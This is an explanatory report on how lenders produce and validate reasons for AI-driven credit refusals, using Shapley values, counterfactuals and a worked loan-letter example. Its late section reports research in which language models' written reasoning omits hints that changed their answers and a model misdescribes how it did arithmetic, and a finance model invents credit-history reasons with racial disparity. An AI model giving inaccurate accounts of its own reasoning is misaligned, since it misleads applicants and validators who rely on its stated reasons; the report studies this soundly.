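The best recent evidence from Europe comes from workshops that the European Central Bank (ECB) held with 13 banks. Ten of the banks reported using AI for credit scoring, and none used generative AI for it (ECB, *AI workshops with banks 2025*, 2025). Their reasons for avoiding generative AI were development time, cost and doubts about its trustworthiness. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that the banks mainly used models based on decision trees for credit scoring, and used neural networks mainly to detect fraud. No bank let its models keep learning after deployment.

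The supervisors chose the 13 from banks that already used AI, and Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from them. According to the ECB's slides, the ten credit-scoring users made up about 67 percent of the large banks that reported such systems in operation, which implies a total of around 15. The ECB had data on 110 large banks for 2024, so these ten appear to have been unusual. More than 85 percent of large supervised banks use AI of some kind, though, according to a speech summarised in iason's *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* (2026).

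Most of the banks told the ECB that they could explain in detail how their systems reached decisions, while others could identify the factors behind an output but not the full process. The banks differed on what "explainability" meant and on what counted as human involvement, which at some banks meant only explaining a decision to a customer who asked.

In the United States, FinRegLab finds that logistic regression is still widespread in credit decisions and that more banks are becoming comfortable with machine learning. Banks tend to prefer fewer inputs, while nonbank lenders are more likely to use thousands. Cometa, in *FinTech and Traditional Banks*, similarly contrasts traditional banks, which use scorecards and regressions, with online lenders, which use tree-based models and neural networks and often depend on post-hoc explanations. Bank examiners therefore often do not visit the lenders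 with the most complex models.

### What is forbidden and what lenders avoid

Lenders sometimes say regulations prevent them from using a model when no rule forbids it. The table separates actual prohibitions from claimed ones for consumer credit decisions.

| Practice | Legal position | What lenders do |
|---|---|---|
| Giving inaccurate reasons for a refusal | Forbidden in the US, whatever the model | Some may do it unknowingly if they do not test their post-hoc method |
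| Scoring applicants with a neural network | Allowed in the US and EU if the lender meets its other duties | The ECB's 13 banks mostly used them for fraud instead |
| Scoring applicants with a large language model | No specific US ban, and outside SR 26-2 | None of the ECB's 13 banks did, and US banks rarely do |
| Letting a credit model keep learning after deployment | No specific US ban, but every update may change the reasons | None of the ECB's 13 banks did |
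| Using a bought-in model that the bank does not fully understand | The United Arab Emirates' central bank treats it as unfit for purpose; US guidance allows it with suitable validation | Half the UK firms in a 2024 survey only partly understood their AI, because other companies supplied it |

The Emirati rule described by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues comes closest to banning black-box models, but even that rule depends on the bank's understanding of a model rather than the model's type. Elsewhere, banks avoid these models mostly because of cost. FinRegLab reports that uncertainty about what regulators expect has slowed adoption, particularly at smaller banks, which have fewer people to validate a complex model. A restricted model is often the sensible choice for these banks, even when a larger competitor could justify a more complex one.

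## Writing the reasons for one refused loan

Once a lender has chosen a model, it has to turn each refusal into a short list of reasons. For a small model, anyone can do the arithmetic by hand, and the reasons listed depend heavily on choices the applicant never sees.

Suppose Daniel asks a US bank for a $6,000 personal loan. He owes $4,100 on credit cards with a combined limit of $5,000, so he is using 82 percent of it. He opened his first credit account 20 months ago.

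### Points lost on a scorecard

The bank uses a scorecard with two factors and a pass mark of 60. Daniel earns 10 of the 60 points available for card use and 15 of the 45 available for length of credit history. He scores 25 in total, so the bank refuses him the loan.

To find the main reason, the bank has to compare him with something. The table shows three possibilities, with invented averages.

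| Compared with | Points lost on card use | Points lost on history | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maximum score | 60 − 10 = 50 | 45 − 15 = 30 | Card use |
| The average applicant at or just above the pass mark | 25 − 10 = 15 | 40 − 15 = 25 | History |
| The average of all applicants | 20 − 10 = 10 | 30 − 15 = 15 | History |

The CFPB's official interpretation of Regulation B accepts a comparison with either average, or any other method with substantially similar results. It does not list distance from the maximum, and the bank could hardly call that method's results similar here, because they reverse the order.

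Even so, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) write in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* that applicants are commonly compared against maximum or near-maximum values. They work at the bank Wells Fargo, so they are well placed to know. Few people come close to a perfect score on card use, so this comparison makes nearly everyone seem to have a card problem.

The bank can list both factors in the letter because there are only two. If the scorecard had 30 factors and the letter had room for four, the bank would use the comparison to choose which four to tell Daniel about.

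### Dividing a joint effect

Subtraction works for a scorecard because the points simply add up. Suppose the bank replaces it with a model in which the two factors interact:

risk = 10U + 40UH

U is 1 if the applicant uses more than 60 percent of his card limits, and H is 1 if his credit history is shorter than three years. Each is 0 otherwise. The bank approves anyone whose risk is 15 or less. Daniel has both problems, so his risk is 50.

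High card use alone adds 10, and a short history alone adds nothing. Together they add another 40, which the bank has to divide between them. The usual method is the Shapley value, from a 1953 paper by game theorist Lloyd Shapley on how to share gains when several players cooperate.

The bank compares Daniel with a baseline applicant who has low card use and a long history (U and H are both 0), so the baseline risk is 0. It switches the factors to Daniel's values one at a time and notes how much each switch adds to the risk. It does this in every possible order, then averages the amounts each factor added.

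| Order | Added by card use | Added by short history |
|---|---|---|
| Card use first | 10 | 40 |
| Short history first | 50 | 0 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

In general, the Shapley value of factor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of factors, and the sum covers every set S of factors that leaves out i. The number of factors in S is |S|, and v(S) is the model's output for an applicant with Daniel's values for the factors in S and the baseline's values for the rest. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in the model's output when i is added to S.

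For card use, S is either empty or contains only short history, and each case has a weight of ½:

φ(card use) = ½ (10 − 0) + ½ (50 − 0) = 30

φ(short history) = ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (50 − 10) = 20

The two values add up to 50, the whole gap between Daniel and the baseline. This version of the calculation is called Baseline Shapley, a name from *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019). Nair and colleagues proposed using it for credit refusals.

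Two factors require four runs of the model, and each additional factor doubles that number. Twenty factors require about a million runs, which Nair and colleagues still consider practical. For larger models, lenders often use SHAP, a family of faster approximations from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

### Finding what would have changed the decision

The bank calculates a counterfactual by changing one of Daniel's factors and running the model again. His risk would be 0 with low card use and 10 with a long history. Both are below 15, so changing either factor would have got him the loan.

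Nobody could work this out from the Shapley values. Subtracting the 20 for short history from his risk of 50 leaves 30, which would suggest another refusal. His actual risk would be 10, because removing either factor removes the whole joint effect.

Most real inputs are amounts, so the lender has to search for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) describes the ideal counterfactual as one that alters the facts as little as possible, but adds that several different counterfactuals will often be more informative than one.

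One reason to offer several counterfactuals is that changing the inputs "as little as possible" has no obvious meaning when they have different units. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes an applicant who could qualify by earning $5,000 more or by staying in his job for another six months. If a raise would take six months of gruelling work, he might as well wait. If he needs the money now and can find a better-paid job, income is the more useful factor to mention, although changing jobs would reset his length of employment and might still get him refused.

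### Ranking causes and giving advice

Barocas and colleagues point out that principal reasons and counterfactuals serve different goals. An applicant can learn from principal reasons which factors counted most against him, and from counterfactuals what he would need to change to be approved next time.

On Daniel's scorecard, history is the main reason for the refusal by either accepted comparison, but full marks for history would raise his score only to 55. Card use is the only factor that could raise it to the required 60 by itself. A letter that named only history would be accurate, but he might wait years for a longer history and still be refused.

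Interactions between factors can make the problem worse. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, imagine a model in which short history and high card use together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. Baseline Shapley splits the 4 points equally between short history and card use, so a letter with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the card use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If the credit bureau had recorded the applicant's card balance wrongly, the letter would give him no reason to check it.

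Ranking factors by how much each would change the result on its own does not solve this. Suppose a model adds a single penalty if an applicant has at least one of two problems, and an applicant has both. Fixing either one alone leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking gives neither problem any weight, although together they account for the whole penalty.

In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) measured how often applicants could use the ordinary reasons for a refusal to get approved. They trained a logistic regression on FICO's home-equity data, listed the four factors with the highest SHAP scores for each refused applicant, and checked whether a realistic change to any one of them would reverse the decision. In 77.3 percent of cases, no such change would have reversed it.

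That figure makes SHAP look worse than it is, because for most of these applicants no single change could have worked. According to Cheon and colleagues, 36.8 percent of those refused needed to change at least two things at once, and 22.2 percent could not have got approval whatever they did. The remaining 41.0 percent could have succeeded with one change, but SHAP listed a suitable factor for only a little over half of them, which is still poor for a letter meant to educate people.

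Cheon and colleagues propose a responsiveness score for each factor, which is the share of possible changes to that factor that would lead to approval. They would highlight only factors that score above zero and could withhold explanations from people with no route to approval. A US lender cannot withhold explanations, because it must give every refused applicant the principal reasons. It can put those reasons in one paragraph and advice on getting approved in another, and calculate each separately.

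### Choosing the baseline

Daniel's Shapley values came from comparing him with someone who had low card use and a long history. The bank would also approve two other kinds of applicant, and using them as baselines gives very different results.

| Approved applicant used as the baseline | Baseline risk | Card use | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low card use, long history | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Low card use, short history | 0 | 50 | 0 |
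| High card use, long history | 10 | 0 | 40 |

When Daniel and the baseline have the same value for a factor, that factor drops out of the explanation. A badly chosen baseline therefore leaves a reason out of the letter, and Daniel has no way to notice.

In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) used simulated credit bureau data to test how much the choice of comparison group matters. They first compared refused applicants with a broad sample of people who had just passed, and then with those whose records the model treated as most similar. Switching groups changed the leading reason for 32 percent of the refusals. Removing the model's errors, by replacing it with the simulation's true risk formula, changed the leading reason for only about 7 percent.

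One applicant in the simulation had an account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53 percent of his card limits. When he was compared with the broad group, which also averaged 53 percent, his overdue account was the leading reason and his card use did not count against him. Card use became the leading reason when he was compared with similar applicants, who had all been overdue at some point but used only 27 percent of their limits. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the shift was unusually large.

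Some baselines are mistakes. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns against setting every input to zero, because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. Zero is the best possible value for missed payments but the worst for months of credit history. Against an all-zero baseline, Daniel's 20 months of history would count in his favour, so his letter would not mention that his history is short.

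Shanklin and colleagues argue for a baseline close to the approval cut-off, because applicants want to know why they fell short of approval, not how they differ from an ideal customer. One of the comparisons in Regulation B's official interpretation also uses such a baseline. In the worked example by Nair and colleagues, however, the baseline applicant has a 1.6 percent chance of default, far below the cut-off of 25 percent.

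This is good advice, but following it with a single baseline could leave a reason out of the letter. The approved applicant nearest to Daniel's cut-off has high card use and a long history, so using that baseline would remove card use from his letter. The bank would do better to average over several approved applicants, as Sudjianto and Burakov do with 50. Averaging the three rows of the table gives about 27 for card use and 20 for short history, so both reasons stay in the letter. The bank should also set its rule for choosing baselines before it sees any applications. Otherwise, it could pick whichever baseline produced the letter least embarrassing to the bank.

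### Turning related inputs into readable reasons

A large credit model may contain dozens of inputs that measure nearly the same thing. If the bank treats each separately, the letter can repeat itself. In the simulated data of Nair and colleagues, one refused applicant's four biggest factors were accounts 30 days overdue (31 percent of the gap), the total amount overdue (29 percent), the age of his credit history (27 percent) and accounts 60 days overdue (17 percent). Three of those four reasons are late payments. When they grouped the related inputs, late payments accounted for 76 percent and the age of the history for 30 percent. (The total is above 100 because his balances counted in his favour.)

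Correlated inputs can also put a false reason in the letter. Some versions of the Shapley calculation fill in a missing factor with values typical of people who resemble the applicant. They can then attribute part of the decision to an input the model does not use, because it is correlated with one the model does use. Sundararajan and Najmi found this in a diabetes model that ignored seven of its ten inputs. Citing such an input in a refusal letter would break the rule that lenders may disclose only factors they actually scored.

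Baseline Shapley attributes nothing to inputs the model doesn't use, but it can create impossible applicants. If the bank combined Daniel's $4,100 balance with the baseline's $20,000 limit and 10 percent card use, the three numbers would contradict each other and the model's output would mean little. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore replace balance, limit and card use together.

Lenders usually connect each group of inputs to a reason code, which stands for a standard phrase in the letter:

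| Inputs in the group | Phrase in the letter |
|---|---|
| Balance, limit and percentage used, on each card and in total | Your card balances are high compared with your limits |
| Age of the oldest account, average age of all accounts | Your credit history is short |
| Payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, total amount overdue | You have missed payments |

The bank should calculate the Shapley value for each group of inputs as a whole. Adding up the values of the individual inputs can give a different answer, as Sudjianto and Burakov point out, so a bank that does this may rank the groups wrongly.

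If a group of inputs is too broad, Daniel's letter has a phrase he could not check or act on, such as "credit record", and if it is too narrow, he gets jargon such as "open bankcard accounts above 50 percent utilisation". The hardest mistake to spot is a clear phrase attached to the wrong inputs. This can happen even with a sensible group, because a large contribution from the card group might come from a high balance or from a low limit. Someone has to check which it was before using the phrase.

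### Deciding how many reasons to give

Some lenders may treat Regulation B's suggested maximum of four reasons as a target. If four factors contributed 30, 20, 1 and 0.5 to the refusal, a letter listing all four would include two trivial ones, and Daniel might spend months trying to improve one of those.

A simple rule is to include every group that accounts for at least a tenth of the gap. If five groups qualify, the bank can include all five or check whether two of them describe the same problem. It should not simply drop the fifth, because it is not allowed to leave out a principal reason.

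### Reasons that are fixed or surprising

Daniel can lengthen his credit history only by waiting. The bank must still mention it, because it has to give the principal reasons for the refusal, including those the applicant can't change. Leaving out such factors would make the letter look more helpful but be less accurate, and it might not help much. When Cheon and colleagues removed unchangeable factors from the SHAP lists, the share of lists with at least one useful factor rose only from 22.7 to 29.7 percent.

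Other factors look easy to change, but the obvious action can make them worse. If Daniel is told that his card use is too high, he might pay off one small card and close it, which would lower his combined limit and could raise the percentage of it he uses. He could also open a new card, which would reduce the percentage without reducing his debt.

Sometimes the problem is in the model itself. In another dataset, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant using 99 percent of his available credit who would have been approved at 66 percent but not at 55 percent. For another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, a change in income would have led to approval only if he earned at least 581 less. If his letter gave "income" as the reason, he would think he needed to earn more. Rewording the letter can't fix this, so the bank should correct the model, for example with the monotonic restrictions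 described in the previous section.

A bank using unfamiliar data may be tempted to replace a true reason, such as a week-old email account, with a false one that sounds normal, such as "We could not verify your identity". CFPB's *Innovation spotlight*, an archived post, listed how to describe new kinds of data as an open question. It also noted that the comparison methods in the official interpretation date from 1982, and that lenders may be unsure how those methods apply to AI models.

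A language model can help with the wording if the bank has already calculated the reasons. In an example from *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the SHAP values for a refused loan and wrote that the applicant had asked for 48 months to repay, compared with an average of about 18 among approved applicants. The text matched the SHAP values.

Asking a language model to supply the reasons itself is much riskier. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) audited mortgage decisions by language models. A model adapted for finance often cited credit history as a reason for refusal, although the prompt contained no credit information. In Georgia it did so 52.6 percent of the time for applications from Black neighbourhoods and 45.9 percent of the time when the same applications came from White neighbourhoods. Someone reading a refusal letter with this reason would see nothing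 unusual, since credit history is among the most common reasons for refusing a loan.

### The finished letter

Daniel's bank used a credit report but no credit score from the bureau. Its letter might read:

> Northfield Bank, [address]
>
> Dear Daniel Marsh,
>
> We have refused your application of 3 March for a personal loan of $6,000. The main reasons were:
>
> 1. Your card balances are high compared with your limits. You owed $4,100 on cards with a combined limit of $5,000, which is 82 percent.
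> 2. Your credit history is short. You opened your oldest account 20 months ago.
>
> These counted against you much more together than either would have alone. With everything else unchanged, we would have approved the loan if you had owed $3,000 or less on the same cards, or if your oldest account had been at least three years old. Closing a card could make the first problem worse. We cannot promise to approve a later application, because our rules or your circumstances may change.
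>
> We used a credit report from [agency, address and toll-free number]. The agency did not make this decision and cannot explain it. If you ask within 60 days of receiving this letter, the agency will send you a free copy. If your balances, limits or account dates are wrong, you can dispute them with the agency.
>
> [ECOA notice, with the name and address of the bank's federal regulator]

The credit report paragraph follows Regulation B's sample forms. The bank added the figures and the advice voluntarily. Adding them took little effort, and they let Daniel check both reasons against his own card statements.

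### The record for a reviewer

The bank should save the calculation when it sends the letter, because the model, the baseline and the phrases may all change later.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data | Credit report of 3 March: balance $4,100, limit $5,000, oldest account 20 months |
| Decision | Model version 2.3; risk 50, approval limit 15; no human review |
| Baseline | Low card use and long history, under the rule adopted in January |
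| Model runs | Neither factor 0; card use only 10; short history only 0; both 50 |
| Contributions | Card use 30, short history 20; total 50, equal to the gap |
| Other approved baselines | 50 and 0; 0 and 40; average of all three, 27 and 20 |
| Reasons | Two reason codes, with the version of the phrase table; no other factor contributed |
| Counterfactuals | Low card use gives 0, long history gives 10; both approved |
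| Letter | Exact text, date sent, and the employee responsible for the template |

With these entries, a reviewer can repeat the four model runs and recalculate both contributions in a few minutes. She can also see that either of the other baselines would have removed a reason from the letter, and ask the bank to justify its choice of baseline.

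## Checking that an explanation is true to the model

A reviewer can check Daniel's letter by running a two-factor model four times. If the bank's model combined 300 inputs, she could not try every combination, so she would have to test the method that produced the reasons instead. Several tests exist, but a false explanation can pass any one of them.

### Agreement with a simpler stand-in

Some post-hoc methods train a simple model, such as a small decision tree, to imitate the complex one. The bank then takes its reasons from the simple model, called a surrogate. The obvious check is to measure how often the two models make the same decision.

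Suppose a stand-in agrees with the bank's model on 95 percent of 10,000 applicants, but on only 70 percent of the 1,000 the model refused. Then 300 refused applicants get reasons from a stand-in that would have approved them. The overall figure is high because the model approved the other 9,000 applicants, and the stand-in agrees on almost 98 percent of those. Even a stand-in that approved everybody would agree with the model on 90 percent of all applicants.

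A validator should therefore ask for the agreement rate among refused applicants, since only they get a letter. The 700 matching refusals are weak evidence that the stand-in gives the model's reasons, because two models can refuse the same person for different reasons. If people with short credit histories also tend to make many credit applications, the model may be using the number of applications while the stand-in uses the length of the history. The two would refuse mostly the same people, but the letters would give the wrong reason.

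LIME, a popular method, approximates the model separately for each applicant. It generates many similar applicants, runs the model on them, fits a weighted sum to the results and reports the weights. The validator can measure how far the weighted sum is from the model's output across the generated applicants. This gap depends on how closely they must resemble the real applicant, which the bank chooses.

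### Changing the inputs that an explanation names

If an explanation correctly names the inputs behind a refusal, improving those inputs should reduce the applicant's predicted risk more than improving others would. FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford tested explanation tools this way on US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) describes nine sets of results, five from companies that sell such tools and four from open-source software. For each of 3,000 refused credit card applicants, the tools had to identify the four inputs that did most to cause the refusal. The models ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs.

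Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers used two indirect tests. In one, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named inputs. If those inputs drove the refusal, the model should refuse that applicant too. In the other, they improved the four inputs and ran the model again. They repeated both tests with four inputs picked at random.

| Average result | SHAP, ranked by push towards refusal | LIME | Random inputs |
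|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models: lookalikes approved (lower is better) | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Complex models: applicants approved after the change (higher is better) | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| Logistic regression: lookalikes approved | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Logistic regression: applicants approved after the change | 9% | 16% | 2% |

On complex models, the LIME tools did little better than chance. SHAP tools did well if they listed the inputs that pushed hardest towards refusal. Others ranked inputs by the size of their effect in either direction, so they could list a factor in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusal. These did worse, and for the weakest SHAP tool the model approved 24 percent of the lookalikes. Two banks could therefore both truthfully tell a supervisor that they use SHAP, even if one sends much less accurate letters.

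The tests also gave conflicting results for logistic regression, where SHAP did better on lookalikes and LIME did better when the researchers changed the inputs. If a validator ran only one of the tests, their choice of tool could depend on which one they ran.

Even with the best tools, most applicants were still refused after the change. Blattner and colleagues explain that each input has little weight in a model with hundreds of inputs, and that related inputs usually move together in real life. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that a reason is false. The test can also miss the either/or penalties described in the previous section, because fixing only one of the two problems doesn't change the decision.

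The study cannot show how many letters would have been wrong, because it compares tools only with each other and with chance. The data supplier also hid the names of some inputs, so the researchers could not test how well a bank turns inputs into phrases. However, FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) points out that a lender can run the same tests on its own model without knowing the true reasons.

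### Small changes to an application

Two applicants whose incomes differ by $10 should usually get the same reasons. To test this, the validator makes small random changes to each application and counts how often the main reason changes. She should also rerun the explanation method on the same applications, since methods that rely on random samples can give different reasons each time.

A tool that gave credit history as the reason for every refusal would pass this test. An accurate explanation can also fail it, because the model may treat two similar people differently, for example by adding a penalty at exactly 60 percent card use. Explanations are suspect when the reasons change between similar people but the model's output barely does.

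*Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals* (Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang, 2026) measures the stability of SHAP explanations separately for each group of people. A bank whose letters give stable explanations on average may still be sending much less reliable explanations to one group.

Counterfactuals need a stability test too. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) discusses a woman whose bank refuses her a loan because her account balance is too low. She assumes that a higher balance will still be enough once she is two years older, but with a complex model it may not be. Before a bank tells an applicant that a higher balance would be enough, it should rerun the model with that balance and with the applicant's age and account dates moved forward.

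### Models with known workings

A validator who already knows how a model works can check an explanation of it directly. For example, she can write a formula that uses card balances and missed payments but ignores eight other inputs, then see whether the explanation tool ever includes one of the eight in its explanations. She could also test the tool on the bank's old scorecard.

*AGOP-IxG* (2026) tested feature attribution methods on artificial data and found that none was best in all conditions. It warns that a lender choosing a method by reputation may get plausible but inaccurate explanations.

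Passing this test with a simple formula is weak evidence that a tool is reliable, since the LIME tools in the FinRegLab study did much better on logistic regression than on complex models. The test formula should therefore include correlated inputs and joint effects. But the formula alone does not determine how to divide a joint effect among the inputs. The test can catch a tool that names an unused input, but it cannot prove that 30 and 20 is the only correct division in Daniel's case.

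### When methods disagree

A validator who runs several explanation methods, planning to trust the reasons they share, may find that the methods disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal disagree on whether a bankruptcy counted for or against the applicant.

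The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. One of their measures is the share of top inputs that two explanations have in common:

agreement = (inputs in both top-k lists) / k

One measure of agreement between two explanations is the share of inputs they have in common, so two lists of four reasons that share two inputs score 0.5. A stricter version also requires the shared inputs to be in the same positions and to push the prediction in the same direction. Disagreement was stronger on a German credit dataset with 20 inputs than on a criminal records dataset with seven, and at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they resolved such disagreements. In 86 percent of the answers, practitioners described an arbitrary rule, such as relying on a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

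The FinRegLab study found the same pattern. On average, two SHAP tools shared 2.4 of their four reasons on the logistic regression but only 1.3 on complex models. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because one tool may name payments 30 days late and another payments 60 days late. Grouping the inputs into broader categories raised the overlap on the logistic regression to 2.8.

Disagreement between explanation methods does not show which one is wrong, or even that one is, because methods with different baselines make different comparisons. Agreement is also weak evidence, because two methods can share a flaw. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes training a model so that explanation methods agree about it. This may make the model easier to explain, but a validator can then no longer treat agreement as independent evidence. A model's owner can also cause explanation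 tools to produce misleading results, and *Post-hoc explanations fail to achieve their purpose in adversarial contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) points out that an owner whose interests conflict with the reader's has a motive to do so.

### What the impossibility results assume

Better tools will not solve all of these problems. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and similar methods can do no better than guessing on some questions.

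For example, suppose a model uses only income and gives an applicant a score of 60, while the baseline group averages 50. SHAP credits her income with +10. Two models can both produce these numbers even if the score rises with income around her level in one and falls in the other, so she cannot tell from the +10 whether earning a little more would raise her score.

The theorem covers any test that uses an attribution to decide how the model behaves near an applicant:

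sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the chance of ruling it out when it is absent. A coin toss scores 0.5 on each, which already adds up to 1. The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the baseline average. If the model just adds up separate effects, each input gets the attribution it would get alone.
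- The possible models are flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way further off. Neural networks are, but linear models are not.
- The baseline includes values well away from the applicant's.
- The user sees only the attribution, and the test has to work for every possible model, including the most awkward.

The last assumption is the easiest to dispute, because a bank's model may not be awkward. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on real data, and SHAP's predictions of whether raising an input would raise or lower the output were still close to guesses. Simpler methods based only on the model's behaviour near the applicant's data sometimes did better on tabular data like that used in lending.

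These results are a strong reason not to base advice on attributions. They are a much weaker objection to using attributions for principal reasons, because Regulation B lets a lender compare the applicant with other people, and SHAP measures that kind of comparison. Unlike an applicant, the bank can also run the model repeatedly with different inputs, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, which matters when a bank retrains its model. Two inputs, such as card balance and percentage of limit used, may contain almost the same information. One version of the model may then rely on the balance and the next, equally accurate, on the percentage. No ranking of the two inputs can be true to both versions, stay the same between them and still put one input above the other. A rejected applicant's letter should be true to the version used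 to decide her application, even if next year's letters differ. Grouping the two inputs under one reason avoids most of the difficulty, and *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives mathematical support for attributing outputs to groups when inputs are correlated.

### Whether a true explanation can reveal a wrong decision

An explanation can be true to the model and still leave a loan applicant unsure whether the model was right about her. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that popular explanation methods cannot settle that question. In one of its examples, LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved a woman's chances. If that is as absurd as it seems, the model is wrong about someone similar to her, but not necessarily about her. Likewise, if a counterfactual shows that the bank would have approved an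 almost identical applicant, the mistake could be that approval rather than her rejection.

The proofs are convincing, but they assume an applicant who knows only general rules, such as that similar people should get similar decisions. A real applicant also knows facts about herself. If her letter mentions a missed payment and her bank statements show that she paid, she can prove that the model used false information. Freiesleben and colleagues accept incorrect inputs as grounds for overturning a decision, and without the letter she might never have looked for the error. They also set aside ethical objections such as discrimination, but a letter can reveal that a decision was based on a forbidden ground, such as part-time income, whether or not she would have repaid the loan.

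They accept two other kinds of evidence: a relevant fact that the model never considered, and disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the bank trains 100 models that are equally accurate overall, and 35 would approve her while 65 would refuse. At least 35 of the models must be wrong about her. That is a good reason for someone to review her file, but it does not show that the refusal was a mistake, since the 65 may be right. Disagreement among models therefore also fails the standard they apply to explanations.

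An explanation is therefore often only the first step in challenging a refusal. The applicant also needs to see the data the bank used and find out whether a correction would change the result. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) similarly proposes letting people test the effect of correcting a disputed item. A bank that keeps the model version and inputs from each refusal could run this test with little effort.

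### What language models write about their reasoning

A language model can write its own explanation, and many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether this reasoning is true to the model, researchers change something in the prompt, check whether the answer changes, and then see whether the reasoning mentions the change.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned it only 25 percent of the time for Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In lending, an applicant's address might act like a hint, affecting a model's decision without appearing in its explanation.

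The problem was already known in older models. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), experiments in 2023 found that models based their answers on superficial cues and then wrote unrelated justifications. They could also reach the same answer after researchers cut their reasoning short or inserted mistakes.

Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without them. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory yes-or-no questions and changes its reasoning to fit. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely so.

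More recent work finds large differences between models and tasks. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews evidence that a model's private reasoning may be more faithful than the text it shows users, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the same gap in models with downloadable weights. This matters to a lender because the reasons in a letter would normally come from the text shown to users. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) cites a 2026 finding that models' written explanations mostly do not contain enough information to account for the models' outputs.

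METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, argued in 2025 that a model's written reasoning can be highly informative even when it is sometimes unfaithful, especially on tasks too hard for the model to do without it. This supports reading the reasoning to look for problems, but not copying it into a refusal letter, which has to be accurate every time.

Published disclosure rates come from other models and tasks, so a validator can't rely on them. To measure the rate for her own model, she could submit 200 loan applications twice, changing only the address. If 40 decisions change and the written reasons mention the address in 10 of those cases, the disclosure rate is 25 percent. She leaves out the other 160 applications because changing the address did not change their decisions.

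### Looking inside a language model

Researchers can also examine the numbers inside a model while it works. A probe is a small program that learns to detect whether those numbers contain a piece of information, such as an applicant's neighbourhood. The model may not use the information a probe finds, so researchers alter the numbers that represent the neighbourhood and see whether the decision changes.

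In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the standard school method. This is unusually direct evidence that a model's description of its own reasoning can be false.

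The researchers wrote that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This kind of inspection can show that a particular fact influenced a particular output, which may be enough to disprove a stated reason. To confirm a full list of principal reasons, a validator would also have to show that nothing else mattered as much, which is far harder. The validator would also need access to the model's internal numbers, which a lender using a closed model over the internet does not have.

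### What a validator can sign off

The validator can avoid much of the uncertainty by choosing a method that needs no approximation. If the bank sorts its 300 inputs into 12 groups, an exact Baseline Shapley calculation takes 4,096 model runs per applicant, which is practical for most credit models. The bank then needs no stand-in. It still has to justify its baseline and its groups, and check that mixing two applicants' data does not describe a person who could not exist.

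For other methods, the bank should set the pass marks before it sees the results, because US regulators have not set any.

| Model | What the validator can sign off | What she cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard or logistic regression | The principal reasons, by recalculating the points against the bank's comparison group | That another comparison group would give the same order |
| Additive model with curves | The same, after checking every curve | That the bank's way of dividing a joint effect is the only correct one |
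| Boosted trees with restrictions | The direction of each restricted input, exact Shapley values for groups, and each counterfactual she has run | A complete description of how the inputs combine |
| Unrestricted trees or neural network | Exact Shapley values for groups and each counterfactual she has run, or an approximate method with its test results for refused applicants | General advice such as "a higher income will help" |
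| Large language model | Whether changing a particular fact changed the decision in her tests | The model's written reasons as the principal reasons for a refusal |

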